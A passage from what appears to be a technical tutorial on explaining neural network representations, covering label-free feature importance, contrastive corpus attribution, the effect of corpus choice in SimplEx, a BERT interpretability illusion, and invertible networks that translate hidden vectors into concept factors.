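So the top-ranked pixels matter to the approximation, and scores designed for the network's output identify them less well. But the test partly favours the projected Jacobian, which measures movement towards h, because the test measures distance from h. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, call a similar success of their own method "perhaps unsurprising" for this reason.

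The test also uses black both as the baseline and as the mask. Blackening a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so the test cannot reveal whether the method wrongly ignores the background. Some of the increase in the residual may also come from the network's reaction to masked images, which are unusual inputs. Finally, the test checks only which pixels rank highest, so it would not detect whether the exact shares were wrong or whether the test image reached the same hidden vector through quite different pixels.

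### Label-free importance

A projected Jacobian is the integrated gradient of a single number, the dot product of g's output with the test case's shift, divided by a constant. A similar dot product extends ordinary feature scores to networks trained without labels, such as autoencoders.

Most feature-scoring methods explain one number, such as the score for "seven". An encoder without labels produces only a hidden vector, and no coordinate is an obvious choice. *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) concludes that typical feature attribution is ill-defined for such models, and constructs interpretable representations instead. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, had proposed a way to keep the existing methods. They hold the input x fixed and define a new function of any other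 input z:

s(z) = g(x) · g(z).

The next step is to apply a standard method, such as Integrated Gradients, to s at z = x. For methods that are linear in the function they explain, this gives the same result as scoring the features for each hidden coordinate separately, weighting those scores by the coordinate's activation, and adding them up. For the input (2,1) in the small network, the first feature scores 4·4 + 3·2 = 22 and the second scores 4·0 + 3·1 = 3.

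If the original method's scores add up to the output minus a constant, the label-free scores add up to ‖h‖² minus a constant. Here the constant is zero, and 22 + 3 = 25. Rotating the axes of the hidden space doesn't change the label-free scores because it doesn't change any dot products, which is useful when the axes have no meaning. *MEDALLION* (2026), which explains low-dimensional maps of data, instead adds up the absolute values of a feature's scores across the coordinates. In the small network, this method gives the first feature 6 points out of 7, or 86%, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes its share to 80%.

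A drawback of weighting by activation is that a unit at zero contributes nothing to the label-free score, even if a stroke in the image is the reason it is at zero. Stretching one coordinate also changes the scores, as it does the corpus residual.

Crabbé and van der Schaar ran a masking test on three networks: a denoising autoencoder for MNIST, an autoencoder for heartbeat recordings, and SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled photographs by bringing the representations of altered copies of the same image close together. Masking the top-ranked features moved the hidden vector significantly further than masking random ones, and Integrated Gradients gave the best ranking for all three. The random control makes this test more informative than the one for SimplEx.

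The same paper extends example scores to models trained without labels. SimplEx and nearest neighbours need no change, because they use only hidden vectors. Influence functions need a loss that does not involve labels, and their gradients must cover only the encoder's parameters, since users typically discard the decoder after training. This approach does not extend in an obvious way to networks like SimCLR, whose loss depends on pairs of inputs. The researchers checked the scores by comparing the classes of the highest- and lowest-scoring training examples with that of the test case. The highest-scoring examples matched much more often, and methods based on hidden vectors usually did better than those based on the loss.

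They also compared four MNIST encoders: three from autoencoders trained to reconstruct, denoise or fill in images, and one from a classifier. Between any two encoders, the correlation was 0.31 to 0.44 for pixel scores but only 0.06 to 0.12 for example scores. They infer that different training tasks do not produce interchangeable representations. That is plausible, but the natural baseline would be two encoders trained on the same task from different random starts, whose scores might also differ.

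A weighted sum over coordinates could lose information if each coordinate had its own meaning. To investigate this, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 autoencoders on each of two datasets, varying the pressure on the hidden units to capture separate properties of the image. Even in the models whose units had the least similar pixel maps, individual maps were hard to interpret. The same unit could respond to the interior of one square and the edges of a similar one. More pressure to separate the properties made the units' maps slightly less alike on MNIST (rank correlation −0.15) but more alike on a dataset of simple shapes (0.43). This is probably because a shape's position and size are both visible at its edges, so two units can capture different properties from the same pixels.

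### Scoring features against a corpus and a foil

Label-free importance explains only why an image's representation is what it is. It cannot answer a question such as which pixels make this dog resemble cats. For that, Lin and colleagues developed COCOA, short for contrastive corpus attribution. The user supplies a corpus, for example cat images, and a foil, which is a set of images to contrast it with. COCOA computes

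γ(x) = (average cosine similarity of g(x) to the corpus) − (average cosine similarity of g(x) to the foil)

and applies a standard feature-scoring method to γ. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one. If the test vector is (4,3), the corpus vector (1,0) and the foil vector (0,1), then γ = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Unlike SimplEx, COCOA highlights features of the test case itself. It also gives all corpus examples equal weight and makes no attempt to rebuild h.

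The formula amounts to a dot product between the test vector's direction and a fixed direction that points towards the corpus and away from the foil. This fixed direction resembles a concept activation vector, but it comes from averages rather than a trained classifier.

Lin and colleagues tested COCOA on two self-supervised image networks and on a classifier of normal and abnormal bone X-rays. They added or removed pixels in order of importance, using a blurred image as the background, and tracked the predicted probability of the corpus class. COCOA did best in nearly every comparison. The table gives the average probabilities for the X-rays with RISE, which scores pixels by hiding random parts of an image. Good rankings have high values for adding pixels and low values for removing them.

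| Pixel ranking | Same class as corpus: adding | Same class: removing | Other class: adding | Other class: removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOA | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Label-free (cosine version) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Random | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

When the image and the corpus belong to different classes, label-free scores do worse than random ones because they highlight pixels typical of the image's own class and receive no information about the corpus. The same-class columns are a fairer comparison, and COCOA's lead there is smaller but clear. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, COCOA found pixels that raised the probability of a corpus class that differed from the image's, but that probability stayed below 0.2% on average, far too low to change the prediction.

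A single corpus image was often enough, and using more than 20 hardly changed the results. Varying the foil from 100 to 5,000 images did not seem to matter. The corpus can also be a sentence if the network is CLIP, which places images and captions in the same hidden space. With captions for "woman" and "rocket", COCOA highlighted the face and the rocket in one photograph of an astronaut. The CLIP results are a few selected examples and were not measured quantitatively.

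Later methods vary what the user compares. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shows which regions of an image bring it closer to a single reference and which move it away. Between a bee and a fly, the wings bring the two closer and the stripes move them apart. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) scores each position in an image encoder's output by its alignment with a prototype vector, so the resulting map has only the encoder's low resolution. *HiLRP* (2026) compares an image with its mirror image to find the pixels responsible for a network's invariance to flipping. It has to treat the lengths of the two images' vectors as constants. Otherwise, the pixel scores would add up to zero, because cosine similarity does not change when a vector gets longer.

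Lin and colleagues acknowledge that COCOA cannot explain a corpus the network has learned nothing about. The calculation would still produce a map, because some pixels always change the similarity a little. A user should therefore first check that the hidden vectors distinguish the corpus from the foil, for instance by training a linear classifier on them and testing it on new images.

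## How the choice of examples changes the explanation

SimplEx lets the user choose the corpus of examples, which does not have to come from the network's training data. Crabbé and colleagues count this as an advantage because training data is not always accessible, and a doctor may find a prediction easier to judge when the explanation consists of patients they know. But this choice also limits which similarities the explanation can contain, and some of those similarities may have little to do with the network.

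### A cancer model in two countries

To show how choosing the examples can be useful, Crabbé and colleagues applied a network they had trained on American patients to predict death from prostate cancer to patients from a British programme, Prostate Cancer UK. The programme's 10,086 patients were generally older than the American patients and at earlier stages of the disease.

The researchers combined 100 British patients with 100 American ones and approximated each patient's hidden vector as a mixture of hidden vectors from a corpus of American patients. They then sorted all 200 by corpus residual, the distance between a patient's hidden vector and the closest such mixture, with the largest first. British patients tended to have larger residuals. Over ten runs, checking patients in this order found the British ones faster than sorting by the error of nearest-neighbour averages. Neither method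 put all the British patients first, because some American patients resemble British ones.

This advantage over nearest neighbours depends on the data. It also appeared in the earlier test with time series, but not in the one with handwritten letters.

A large residual means that no mixture of corpus examples comes close to the test case, but the network may still have been trained on similar cases. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the test vector (3,3) had a residual of 1.41 with the corpus (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4). Adding a corpus example at (4,4) reduces the residual to zero without changing the network. Similarly, a corpus of British patients would probably give British patients small residuals, even if the network had not been trained on such patients. The residual can therefore identify cases unlike the training data only if the corpus represents that data, a condition that Crabbé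 and colleagues state.

They then imagined two doctors, one American and one British, who each explain the model's predictions using 1,000 patients from their own country. Each doctor knows the model's prediction and the actual outcome for every patient in their corpus. The paper shows the explanations for two British patients whose outcomes the model got wrong. For one of them, both doctors have reason to doubt the prediction, because the mixtures consist mostly of patients the model also got wrong.

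For the other patient, the doctors would disagree. Every American patient in the mixture has very similar features and a correct prediction, so the American doctor has no reason for doubt. The British doctor, however, sees that the model was wrong about the most relevant patient in the mixture.

This disagreement comes from the recorded outcomes in the corpus, which SimplEx does not use when it calculates the weights, and not from the hidden representation. The network gives two patients with identical features the same vector h wherever they live, so h cannot show that similar patients fare differently in Britain. The residual would probably not have shown this either, since the American corpus contained close matches. A plain nearest-neighbour search through British records might well have raised the same doubt.

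Crabbé and colleagues describe the two cases as typical, but they don't report how often a doctor could anticipate an error this way, or how many correct predictions would look equally suspicious. False alarms could be common. A version of the model was wrong about roughly 15% of the American test patients. If such errors were spread evenly through a corpus, an explanation of five patients would include at least one the model got wrong 56% of the time.

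For some patients in the data, the tumour's grade does not match the two scores that should determine it, partly because some entries are estimates of missing values. Crabbé and colleagues therefore warn against using their models in medicine.

### A survey of ten clinicians

The researchers also asked ten clinicians about a single explanation. The model had predicted that a patient called Joe would die of prostate cancer. SimplEx represented Joe as a mixture of two other patients, 66% Bill, who had died of the disease, and 34% Max, who had survived. The explanation included the projected Jacobian of each feature of Bill and Max. The clinicians rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral.

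| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The values of the weights are important | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal weights would lose valuable information | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| It is important to know which features make two patients more or less similar | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| It is important that clinicians can choose the corpus patients | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| The prediction for Joe would be doubtful if Bill had not died of his cancer | 6 | 1 | 3 |

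Only the statement about features has clear support. If all ten clinicians had answered by tossing a coin, six or more would have agreed with a given statement 38% of the time, and nine or more about 1% of the time.

Crabbé and colleagues present the free choice of corpus as a main strength of SimplEx, but more people opposed it than supported it, and three of the five opponents disagreed strongly. Crabbé and colleagues reply that the freedom has no downside, because a clinician who doesn't want to choose can use a sample of the training data. This does avoid extra effort, but a clinician who does choose can still end up with a misleading corpus.

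The survey is weak evidence in other respects too. It measured opinions about one case with two corpus patients, and that case made the weights look especially useful, because equal weights would have turned a mixture that leans towards death into an even split. No clinician made decisions with and without SimplEx, so we can't tell whether the explanation would have helped anyone notice a wrong prediction. The nine clinicians who wanted to know the important features could not judge whether the projected Jacobians identify those features correctly.

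### The same coordinate with different top examples

The two doctors at least drew on real differences between patients, but every corpus could show a clear pattern that is not a general property of the network's representation.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, noticed the effect of example choice while using a common method for interpreting a single coordinate of a hidden representation. They collected the inputs with the highest values on that coordinate and looked for what those inputs had in common. The version of BERT they studied is a language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers.

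The sentences that produced the highest values at coordinate 221 in the last layer differed from one dataset to another. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, they were questions about what various songs mean. Among 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia-based question-answering dataset, they started with a date and described a historical event. In a sample of 198,085 sentences from novels, they described a character taking something out of a coat or briefcase. Anyone who had looked at only one of these datasets would have reached a plausible interpretation that seemed well supported.

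To find out how common this is, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from these three datasets and a fourth from Wikipedia. Each set contained the top sentences for a coordinate, the top sentences for a random direction in the hidden space, or random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not how they had been selected. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. On average, each coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

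Random directions produced patterns among their top examples as often as individual coordinates did. A pattern alone therefore doesn't show that the network has dedicated a coordinate to a concept, although people often take it as a sign that it has.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of the hidden space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and a linear classifier can identify with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. Sentences that are close together also tend to be similar. The top sentences for a direction may therefore share a topic because they are neighbours at the edge of one dataset's region, even if moving along the direction elsewhere does not lead to more sentences on that topic. The top sentences from another dataset lie at a different edge and may share a different topic.

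They tested this with a score for how closely the distances among the top sentences match the distances to their nearest neighbours in the full space. Directions with a visible pattern averaged 0.026, and directions without one averaged 0.010. The difference is statistically significant, but both values are tiny for a score that can reach 1, so this part of the explanation has less support than the separation of the datasets.

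A few unusual sentences also recur among the top examples. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of all the top places, and one question about a rap lyric was a top sentence for 56 coordinates. But removing these outliers did not eliminate the illusion. Annotators may also have seen some patterns that were not there. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 in 25.

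The coordinates still have some meaning. The researchers tested whether each of 915 common words and word fragments became steadily more or less frequent as a coordinate increased. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of the word-coordinate pairs showed such a trend, compared with about 2% expected by chance. In all four datasets, 1.9% of pairs showed it, which is far more than chance would produce, but most of the relationships found in one dataset did not carry over to all the others.

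SimplEx is probably less prone to this illusion because it has to match a whole vector rather than a single coordinate. But the user still looks at a handful of examples and asks what they share, and the answer depends on the corpus. If a surgeon builds a corpus only from patients who had surgery, every explanation will consist of surgical patients, whether or not the treatment affects what the network computes.

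### Whether examples help people predict a network

A pattern that people see in examples should help them predict what the network does with new inputs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They studied single units, each the output of one filter averaged over the image.

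Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. They then had to say which of two new photographs activates the unit strongly. With photographs as examples, they were right 92% of the time. With synthetic images, which a computer had optimised to activate the unit as much as possible, they were right 82% of the time. Without examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. People with experience of such networks did no better than people without it.

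In a second experiment, participants who saw a single strongly activating photograph got 73% right, compared with 91% for those who saw the full set of eighteen. Some participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. A SimplEx explanation doesn't include contrasting examples like these, but a user could easily add a few corpus examples whose hidden vectors are far from the test case's.

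This task was easy by design, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes. Participants also only had to notice a general resemblance. If all the examples show dogs, a participant can pick the photograph of a dog without knowing whether the unit responds to eyes, fur or the grass in the background.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that does require this knowledge. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch covered the part where it reduced the activation most, and the other covered the part where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the unit more. For each type of example, the researchers recruited a separate group of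 50 people online.

Participants who saw no examples were right 60% of the time, and those who saw natural or synthetic examples were right 66% to 68% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible, which requires no examples, is right 63% of the time. The examples helped, but knowing which part of an image matters seems to have contributed very little to the 92% accuracy in the earlier experiment.

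*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied the original task to 767 units from nine image networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images. With natural examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

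For two of the networks, the researchers kept the examples the same but made the test photographs less extreme. At around the 99th percentile of activation, where photographs still activate a unit more than almost all other images do, accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell nearly to the level of guessing when the examples were synthetic. It dropped further at the 95th percentile. This harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at the very top of its range and to something else below it, but the researchers found no sign of this in the activations, which had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. The top examples gave people a limited idea of how a unit behaves across ordinary images.

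These percentages do not apply directly to SimplEx, which explains whole vectors and selects examples that fit a particular case rather than extreme ones. Crabbé and colleagues did not run a prediction test of this kind. The occlusion results are still relevant because a user who sees that the network represents Joe as similar to Bill may guess why, and people who made comparable guesses about images were often wrong. This is a reason to add feature scores, though they would need the same kind of test.

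### Similarity that does not depend on the trained network

Examples can also look convincing simply because the inputs are alike. Two photographs of white cats on green sofas are similar by almost any measure, including one that ignores the network. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 measures for picking the most similar training example, using two image, two text and two tabular datasets.

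The randomisation test ranks the training examples by similarity to a test case twice, once with the trained network and once with one that has random weights. A similarity measure fails if the two rankings agree closely, because it then depends mainly on the input.

They also checked whether the most similar example belongs to the class the network predicts for the test case. For a stricter test, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained a network to tell only these two apart, and checked whether the most similar example came from the same original class as the test case. The table gives average success rates for some of the measures.

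| Similarity measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same original class after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | Fails | 62% | 64% |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Passes | 88% | 63% |
| Distance across all hidden layers | Fails | 85% | 69% |
| Dot product in the last hidden layer | Fails | 58% | 28% |
| Influence functions | Passes | 37% | 31% |
| Cosine similarity of loss gradients | Passes | 99.6% | 75% |

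The distance in the last hidden layer is the measure closest to SimplEx, which minimises this distance for a mixture of examples instead of a single one. It passes the randomisation test, which is a good sign for SimplEx. The distance across all layers fails the test, and because it includes the earlier layers, this is a reason for caution about running SimplEx on them.

Dot products work poorly as a similarity measure because they increase with vector length. A few training examples with unusually long vectors rank as the most similar to many test cases, regardless of class. Influence functions have the same weakness because a few examples have very large gradients.

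Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of the loss gradients, which compares how two examples would change the network's weights in training. Its near-perfect result for classes comes partly from the examples' labels, which the gradients depend on. For a simple linear classifier, the paper shows that the similarity contains a factor that is never negative when the labels match and can be negative when they differ. SimplEx and the distance in the last hidden layer do not use the labels, so the 88% result is more informative than it looks next to 99.6%.

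The last column is harder to interpret. After the merging, the last hidden layer was no better than the raw inputs at finding an example from the same original class. Hanawa and colleagues regard examples from a different original class as a defect, because a user will not accept a frog as the explanation for why a cat is an animal. They also confirmed that their networks capture the original classes to some extent. But training a network only to separate animals from vehicles does little to push cats away from frogs in its last layer, so the frog may be the cat's nearest neighbour there. If it is, a method that returned another cat instead would give a more convincing explanation but describe the network less accurately.

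### Checks for a user

A user can repeat an explanation with several corpora, which should be the same size because adding examples to a corpus never increases the residual and often reduces it. Random samples from one population should lead to the same conclusion about the test case. If they don't, the conclusion depends on which examples were drawn. Corpora from different populations may disagree for good reasons, as with the two doctors, and then the corpus that resembles the test case's own population deserves more attention.

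The blind comparison in the BERT study is also easy to copy. A colleague shuffles the examples with the largest weights together with random ones, and the user looks for patterns without knowing which is which. For SimplEx, the random examples should come from the class that the network predicts. Otherwise, if that class is seven, the user could pick out the weighted examples just because the others are not sevens. If the weighted sevens look no different from random sevens, the explanation adds little beyond the predicted class. Running SimplEx on an untrained copy of the network is also useful. If the same examples get the largest weights, their similarity is probably already present in the inputs.

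For a stricter check, the user writes down the pattern they see in the examples, uses it to predict how the network will treat new inputs, and compares their accuracy with that of someone who has seen no examples. The new inputs should include ordinary cases as well as extreme ones.

For the cancer model, this would mean taking several hundred British patients and comparing the model's error rate on those whose most heavily weighted corpus patient it had classified wrongly with its error rate on the rest. The comparison should also include the model's own probabilities, because a predicted risk of 51% is a reason for doubt even without a corpus. Small benefits take a lot of data to detect. Reliably telling an accuracy of 67% from one of 60%, the difference that examples made in the occlusion experiment, takes about 740 independent answers per group by a standard calculation.

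## Translating a hidden representation with an invertible network

SimplEx compares h with the vectors of other examples and leaves the concepts for the user to guess. Shown three sevens, the user cannot tell whether shape, slant or colour links them to the test image. Esser and colleagues instead train a second network, T, that rewrites h as a list of factors:

u = T(h) = (u₀, u₁, …, u_K).

Each factor is a block of coordinates. For the digit classifier, u₁ has 22 numbers meant for the digit, u₂ has 11 meant for the colour, and the residual factor u₀ has the remaining 31. T is invertible, so T⁻¹ turns u back into the original h.

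This lets a user edit one concept at a time. For a red seven, the user computes h and u, replaces the colour block of u with that of a green image, and applies T⁻¹ to get an edited vector h*. The classifier's remaining layers l then turn h* into scores. If the scores hardly change, the classifier makes little use of whatever that block contains. If the network is an autoencoder, l is its decoder and the result is an edited image. The original network stays unchanged, and T trains only on hidden vectors.

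### What invertibility guarantees

Without an edit, T⁻¹(T(h)) = h, so sending a hidden vector h through T and back doesn't change the prediction. Two different hidden vectors also never share the same u, so one can compute anything from u that one can compute from h, by applying T⁻¹ first. This includes information that nobody thought to name, which is why the method needs a residual factor. Invertibility also requires u to have exactly as many coordinates as h.

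Invertibility alone does not make u meaningful. Reversing the order of the 64 coordinates is invertible, and so is rotating the axes, but the result is as hard to interpret as h. U has to become meaningful through training, which requires an architecture that stays invertible whatever its weights are and a loss that is low when each block holds the right information.

### Coupling layers

Ordinary layers often destroy information. A ReLU, for example, turns every negative number into zero. *Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016) avoids this with affine coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the vector unchanged and uses it to compute a scale and a shift for the other part. To undo the step, one computes the same scale and shift again from the unchanged part, then subtracts the shift from the other part and divides the result by the scale.

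A single step of this kind leaves half of the vector as it was. Esser and colleagues therefore use two steps per layer. If p and q are the two halves of the vector, the layer computes

p′ = p · s₁(q) + t₁(q),
q′ = q · s₂(p′) + t₂(p′).

The functions s and t are small ordinary networks. They don't need to be invertible, because the inverse never runs them backwards. For example, let p = 2 and q = 1, and let both steps use s(a) = 1 + a² and t(a) = −3a².

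| Direction | Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | New p′ from p and q | 2 · (1 + 1²) − 3 · 1² | p′ = 1 |
| Forward | New q′ from q and p′ | 1 · (1 + 1²) − 3 · 1² | q′ = −1 |
| Back | Old q from q′ and p′ | (−1 + 3 · 1²) / (1 + 1²) | q = 1 |
| Back | Old p from p′ and q | (1 + 3 · 1²) / (1 + 1²) | p = 2 |

Neither s nor t is invertible here, since 1 and −1 give the same values, but the layer still recovers (2, 1) exactly.

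The inverse would fail if a scale were zero. The formula in the paper allows this, but the code Esser and colleagues released prevents it. The code limits the output of each scale network to between −1 and 1 and then exponentiates it, so every scale lies between 0.37 and 2.72.

### Normalisation and shuffling

In the released code, each block of T applies activation normalisation, then a coupling layer, then a shuffle.

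Activation normalisation, or actnorm, comes from *Glow* (2018), an invertible network for generating images. It shifts and scales each coordinate separately, starting with values that give each coordinate a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the first batch of data. Training then adjusts these values like any other weights. If a coordinate has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on that batch, the layer initially maps 9 to (9 − 5)/2 = 2. The inverse maps 2 back to 2 · 2 + 5 = 9.

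The shuffle reorders the coordinates using a permutation that the code picks at random once and then keeps. Without it, the same 32 coordinates would always form one half, and coordinates in the same half do not directly affect each other within a coupling step. Glow instead uses a learned mixing step, whose determinant is needed for training. *Generative Flows as a General Purpose Solution for Inverse Problems* (2021) points out that the computation needed for this determinant grows with the cube of the number of channels. A fixed shuffle does not require this computation.

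For hidden vectors of 64 numbers, T has 12 blocks, each with four small networks whose hidden layers have 512 units. The layer sizes in the code add up to about 27 million weights, about nine times as many as the roughly 3 million in the digit classifier that T is used to explain. Nobody could understand T by reading its weights, so a user has to judge the factors by how they behave.

### The change-of-variables formula

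Esser and colleagues train T so that u follows a standard normal distribution, in which the coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. They want factors that are easy to sample, and any point between two samples to be a plausible sample too. The second property holds better for factors with few coordinates. With 64 coordinates, the midpoint between two random samples is typically closer to the origin than over 99.9% of samples, compared with about 90% for 11 coordinates.

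Training adjusts T to make the observed hidden vectors as probable as possible under this assumption. The assumption gives a probability density for u, but the data consist of values of h, so the density has to be converted. Density is probability per unit of volume. Suppose T halves a single number. An interval of length 0.2 in h becomes an interval of length 0.1 in u with the same total probability, so the density in h is half the density in u. In general,

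p(h) = p(u) · |det T′(h)|, with u = T(h).

T′(h) is the Jacobian matrix, which contains the derivative of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which T stretches or shrinks a tiny volume around h.

Computing the determinant of a large matrix takes many operations. With standard methods, the number grows with the cube of the number of coordinates, and that cube is about 8.6 billion for the 2,048-number vectors in one of the experiments. Coupling layers avoid this because their steps have triangular Jacobians. In the first step, q does not change and p′ depends on p only through the scale, so all the entries on one side of the Jacobian's diagonal are zero. Its determinant is therefore the product of its diagonal entries, which are ones and the scales. In the example above, both scales are 2, so the two steps together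 have a determinant of 2 · 2 = 4. The full matrix of derivatives at (2, 1) has the rows (2, −2) and (−8, 10), and calculating its determinant directly also gives 20 − 16 = 4.

The logarithms of the layers' determinants add up. Each coupling or actnorm layer contributes the sum of the logarithms of its scales. A shuffle doesn't change volume, so it contributes zero. As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes, the computation for a coupling layer grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates it transforms.

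A chain of invertible maps of this kind is a normalizing flow. *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows* (2015) uses this name for the series of distributions that the successive maps produce. *Normalizing Flows* (2019), a review, describes the usual purpose as turning a simple distribution into a complicated one. The individual coordinates of the simple distribution don't need to mean anything for that purpose, but in T they serve as the explanation.

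### Training without pairs

The negative logarithm of a standard normal density is ½‖u‖² plus a constant. With the change-of-variables formula, the loss without any information about concepts is therefore

L = average over the data of [ ½‖T(h)‖² − log|det T′(h)| ].

The first term is lowest when u is zero. The second prevents T from shrinking everything to zero, because shrinking reduces the determinant. Suppose h is a single number with mean 0 and variance 4, and T multiplies it by c. The average loss is 2c² − log c, which is lowest at c = ½, where u has a variance of 1.

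The paper prints this loss with a minus sign in front of ‖T(h)‖² and without the ½, and the version in the conference proceedings has the same error. In the example, the printed loss would be −4c² − log c, which falls without limit as c grows, so training would make u larger and larger. The released code has the correct sign.

### The pair loss

To give a factor a meaning, Esser and colleagues use pairs of inputs that share one concept F. Let u^a and u^b be the translations of the two inputs. The first input follows the same standard normal distribution as before. For the second, the model assumes that

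- the shared factor u_F^b is normal with mean σu_F^a and variance 1 − σ²,
- every other factor of u^b, including the residual, is standard normal and independent of u^a.

The correlation between the shared factors is σ, which the paper sets to 0.9. The part of u_F^b shared with u_F^a contributes a variance of σ², and the remaining variance of 1 − σ² brings the total to 1 for the second input, the same as for the first.

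A normal density with mean m and variance v has a negative logarithm of (u − m)²/(2v) plus a constant. The loss for one pair adds up these terms for all the coordinates and subtracts the two log-determinants:

ℓ = ½‖u^a‖² + ½ Σ_{k≠F} ‖u_k^b‖² + ‖u_F^b − σu_F^a‖² / (2(1 − σ²)) − log|det T′(h^a)| − log|det T′(h^b)|.

The sum over k ≠ F includes the residual factor. Training minimises the average of ℓ over pairs for all the concepts.

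We can see how this sorts information into blocks by looking at a single coordinate of u^b with variance 1. Its average contribution to the loss depends on which block it is in and how strongly it correlates with the same coordinate of u^a.

| Correlation between the two inputs | Average cost in the shared factor | Average cost in any other factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.76 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.39 | 0.50 |
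| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

If a coordinate in the digit block held the colour, two sevens with independent colours would differ in that coordinate, and its average loss would be 4.76 instead of 0.50. A coordinate in the colour block that held the digit would likewise raise the loss for pairs that share only a colour. The loss is therefore lowest when each block holds what its pairs have in common.

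The right-hand column does not depend on the correlation, so the loss does not directly penalize digit information in the residual factor. Copying information from the digit block into the residual factor would raise the loss, because the model treats the factors of a single input as independent. But if the digit block misses some detail of the digit, the residual factor can encode that detail without violating any assumption about an individual input. The detail still tends to end up in the digit block, because that block's coordinates have to encode something and digit information adds the least to the loss there.

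A σ below 1 allows for badly matched pairs. At σ = 1 the shared factors would have to be identical, and the formula would divide by zero. The paper uses 0.9, but the released code uses 0.975, which raises the penalty for an uncorrelated coordinate in the shared factor about fourfold, from 4.76 to 19.75.

The printed pair loss also leaves out the halves while keeping the log-determinants as they are. This only rescales the factors, since multiplying every coordinate of u by √2 turns the printed loss into the correct one, apart from a constant. Training with the printed loss would thus find the same factors divided by √2, with a variance of ½ instead of 1. The correlation between shared factors would still be σ. The mistake would show only when someone drew random factors with a variance of 1 and put them through T⁻¹, because such samples would be too spread out. The released code includes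 the halves.

### How many coordinates each concept gets

Since u has a fixed number of coordinates, the user has to decide how to divide them among the factors before training T. Esser and colleagues estimate the shares from the original network alone. If the classifier's hidden representation contains colour, the hidden vectors of two images with the same colour should be more alike than those of two random images. For each coordinate, they calculate the correlation between the two members of many such pairs. The printed formula adds these correlations up over all N coordinates to get a score s_F for each concept. The residual factor gets the highest possible score, N. A softmax then turns the scores into shares:

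N_F = N · exp(s_F) / Σ_k exp(s_k), rounded down.

Whatever the rounding leaves over goes to the residual factor.

This cannot be how they got the reported numbers. Working backwards from the shares gives the average correlation each concept would need. The third column uses the printed formula, and the fourth assumes the score is an average with a maximum of 1.

| Network and concept | Coordinates | Correlation needed if scores are sums | Correlation needed if scores are averages |
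|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, digit | 12 | 0.985 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Autoencoder, colour | 19 | 0.992 | about 0.5 |
| Classifier, digit | 22 | 0.995 | about 0.7 |
| Classifier, colour | 11 | 0.985 | 0 to 0.1 |

If the scores were sums, a red 3 and a red 8 would have almost the same hidden vector, even though the network tells digits apart with 97% accuracy. With more realistic average correlations of 0.7 for the digit and 0 for the colour, the sums would be 45 and 0, against 64 for the residual. After the exponentials, the residual factor would get all 64 coordinates, leaving none for the digit or the colour.

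The released code confirms that the scores are a kind of average. It divides the summed covariances by the summed variances, so coordinates that vary more have more weight. It also gives the residual a score of 1. With a digit score of 0.7 and a colour score of 0, this produces exactly the reported split of 22, 11 and 31.

A concept that is not encoded in the hidden vectors therefore still receives 11 coordinates, so the classifier's 11 coordinates for colour are not evidence that it kept any colour information. With two concepts and scores between 0 and 1, each concept receives between 9 and 27 of the 64 coordinates.

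A low score does not show that a concept is missing, either. The autoencoder's digit score is also close to 0, although its code must contain the digit's shape for the decoder to redraw it. The score only measures agreement within single coordinates. Two sevens that differ in handwriting and colour can have quite different codes, even if a suitable combination of coordinates would identify both as sevens.

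The estimates also vary a little between networks. For the autoencoder they released later, Esser and colleagues report 13 coordinates for the digit and 17 for the colour. The released settings for translating that autoencoder do not use these estimates, but split the 64 coordinates into roughly equal blocks of 22, 22 and 20.

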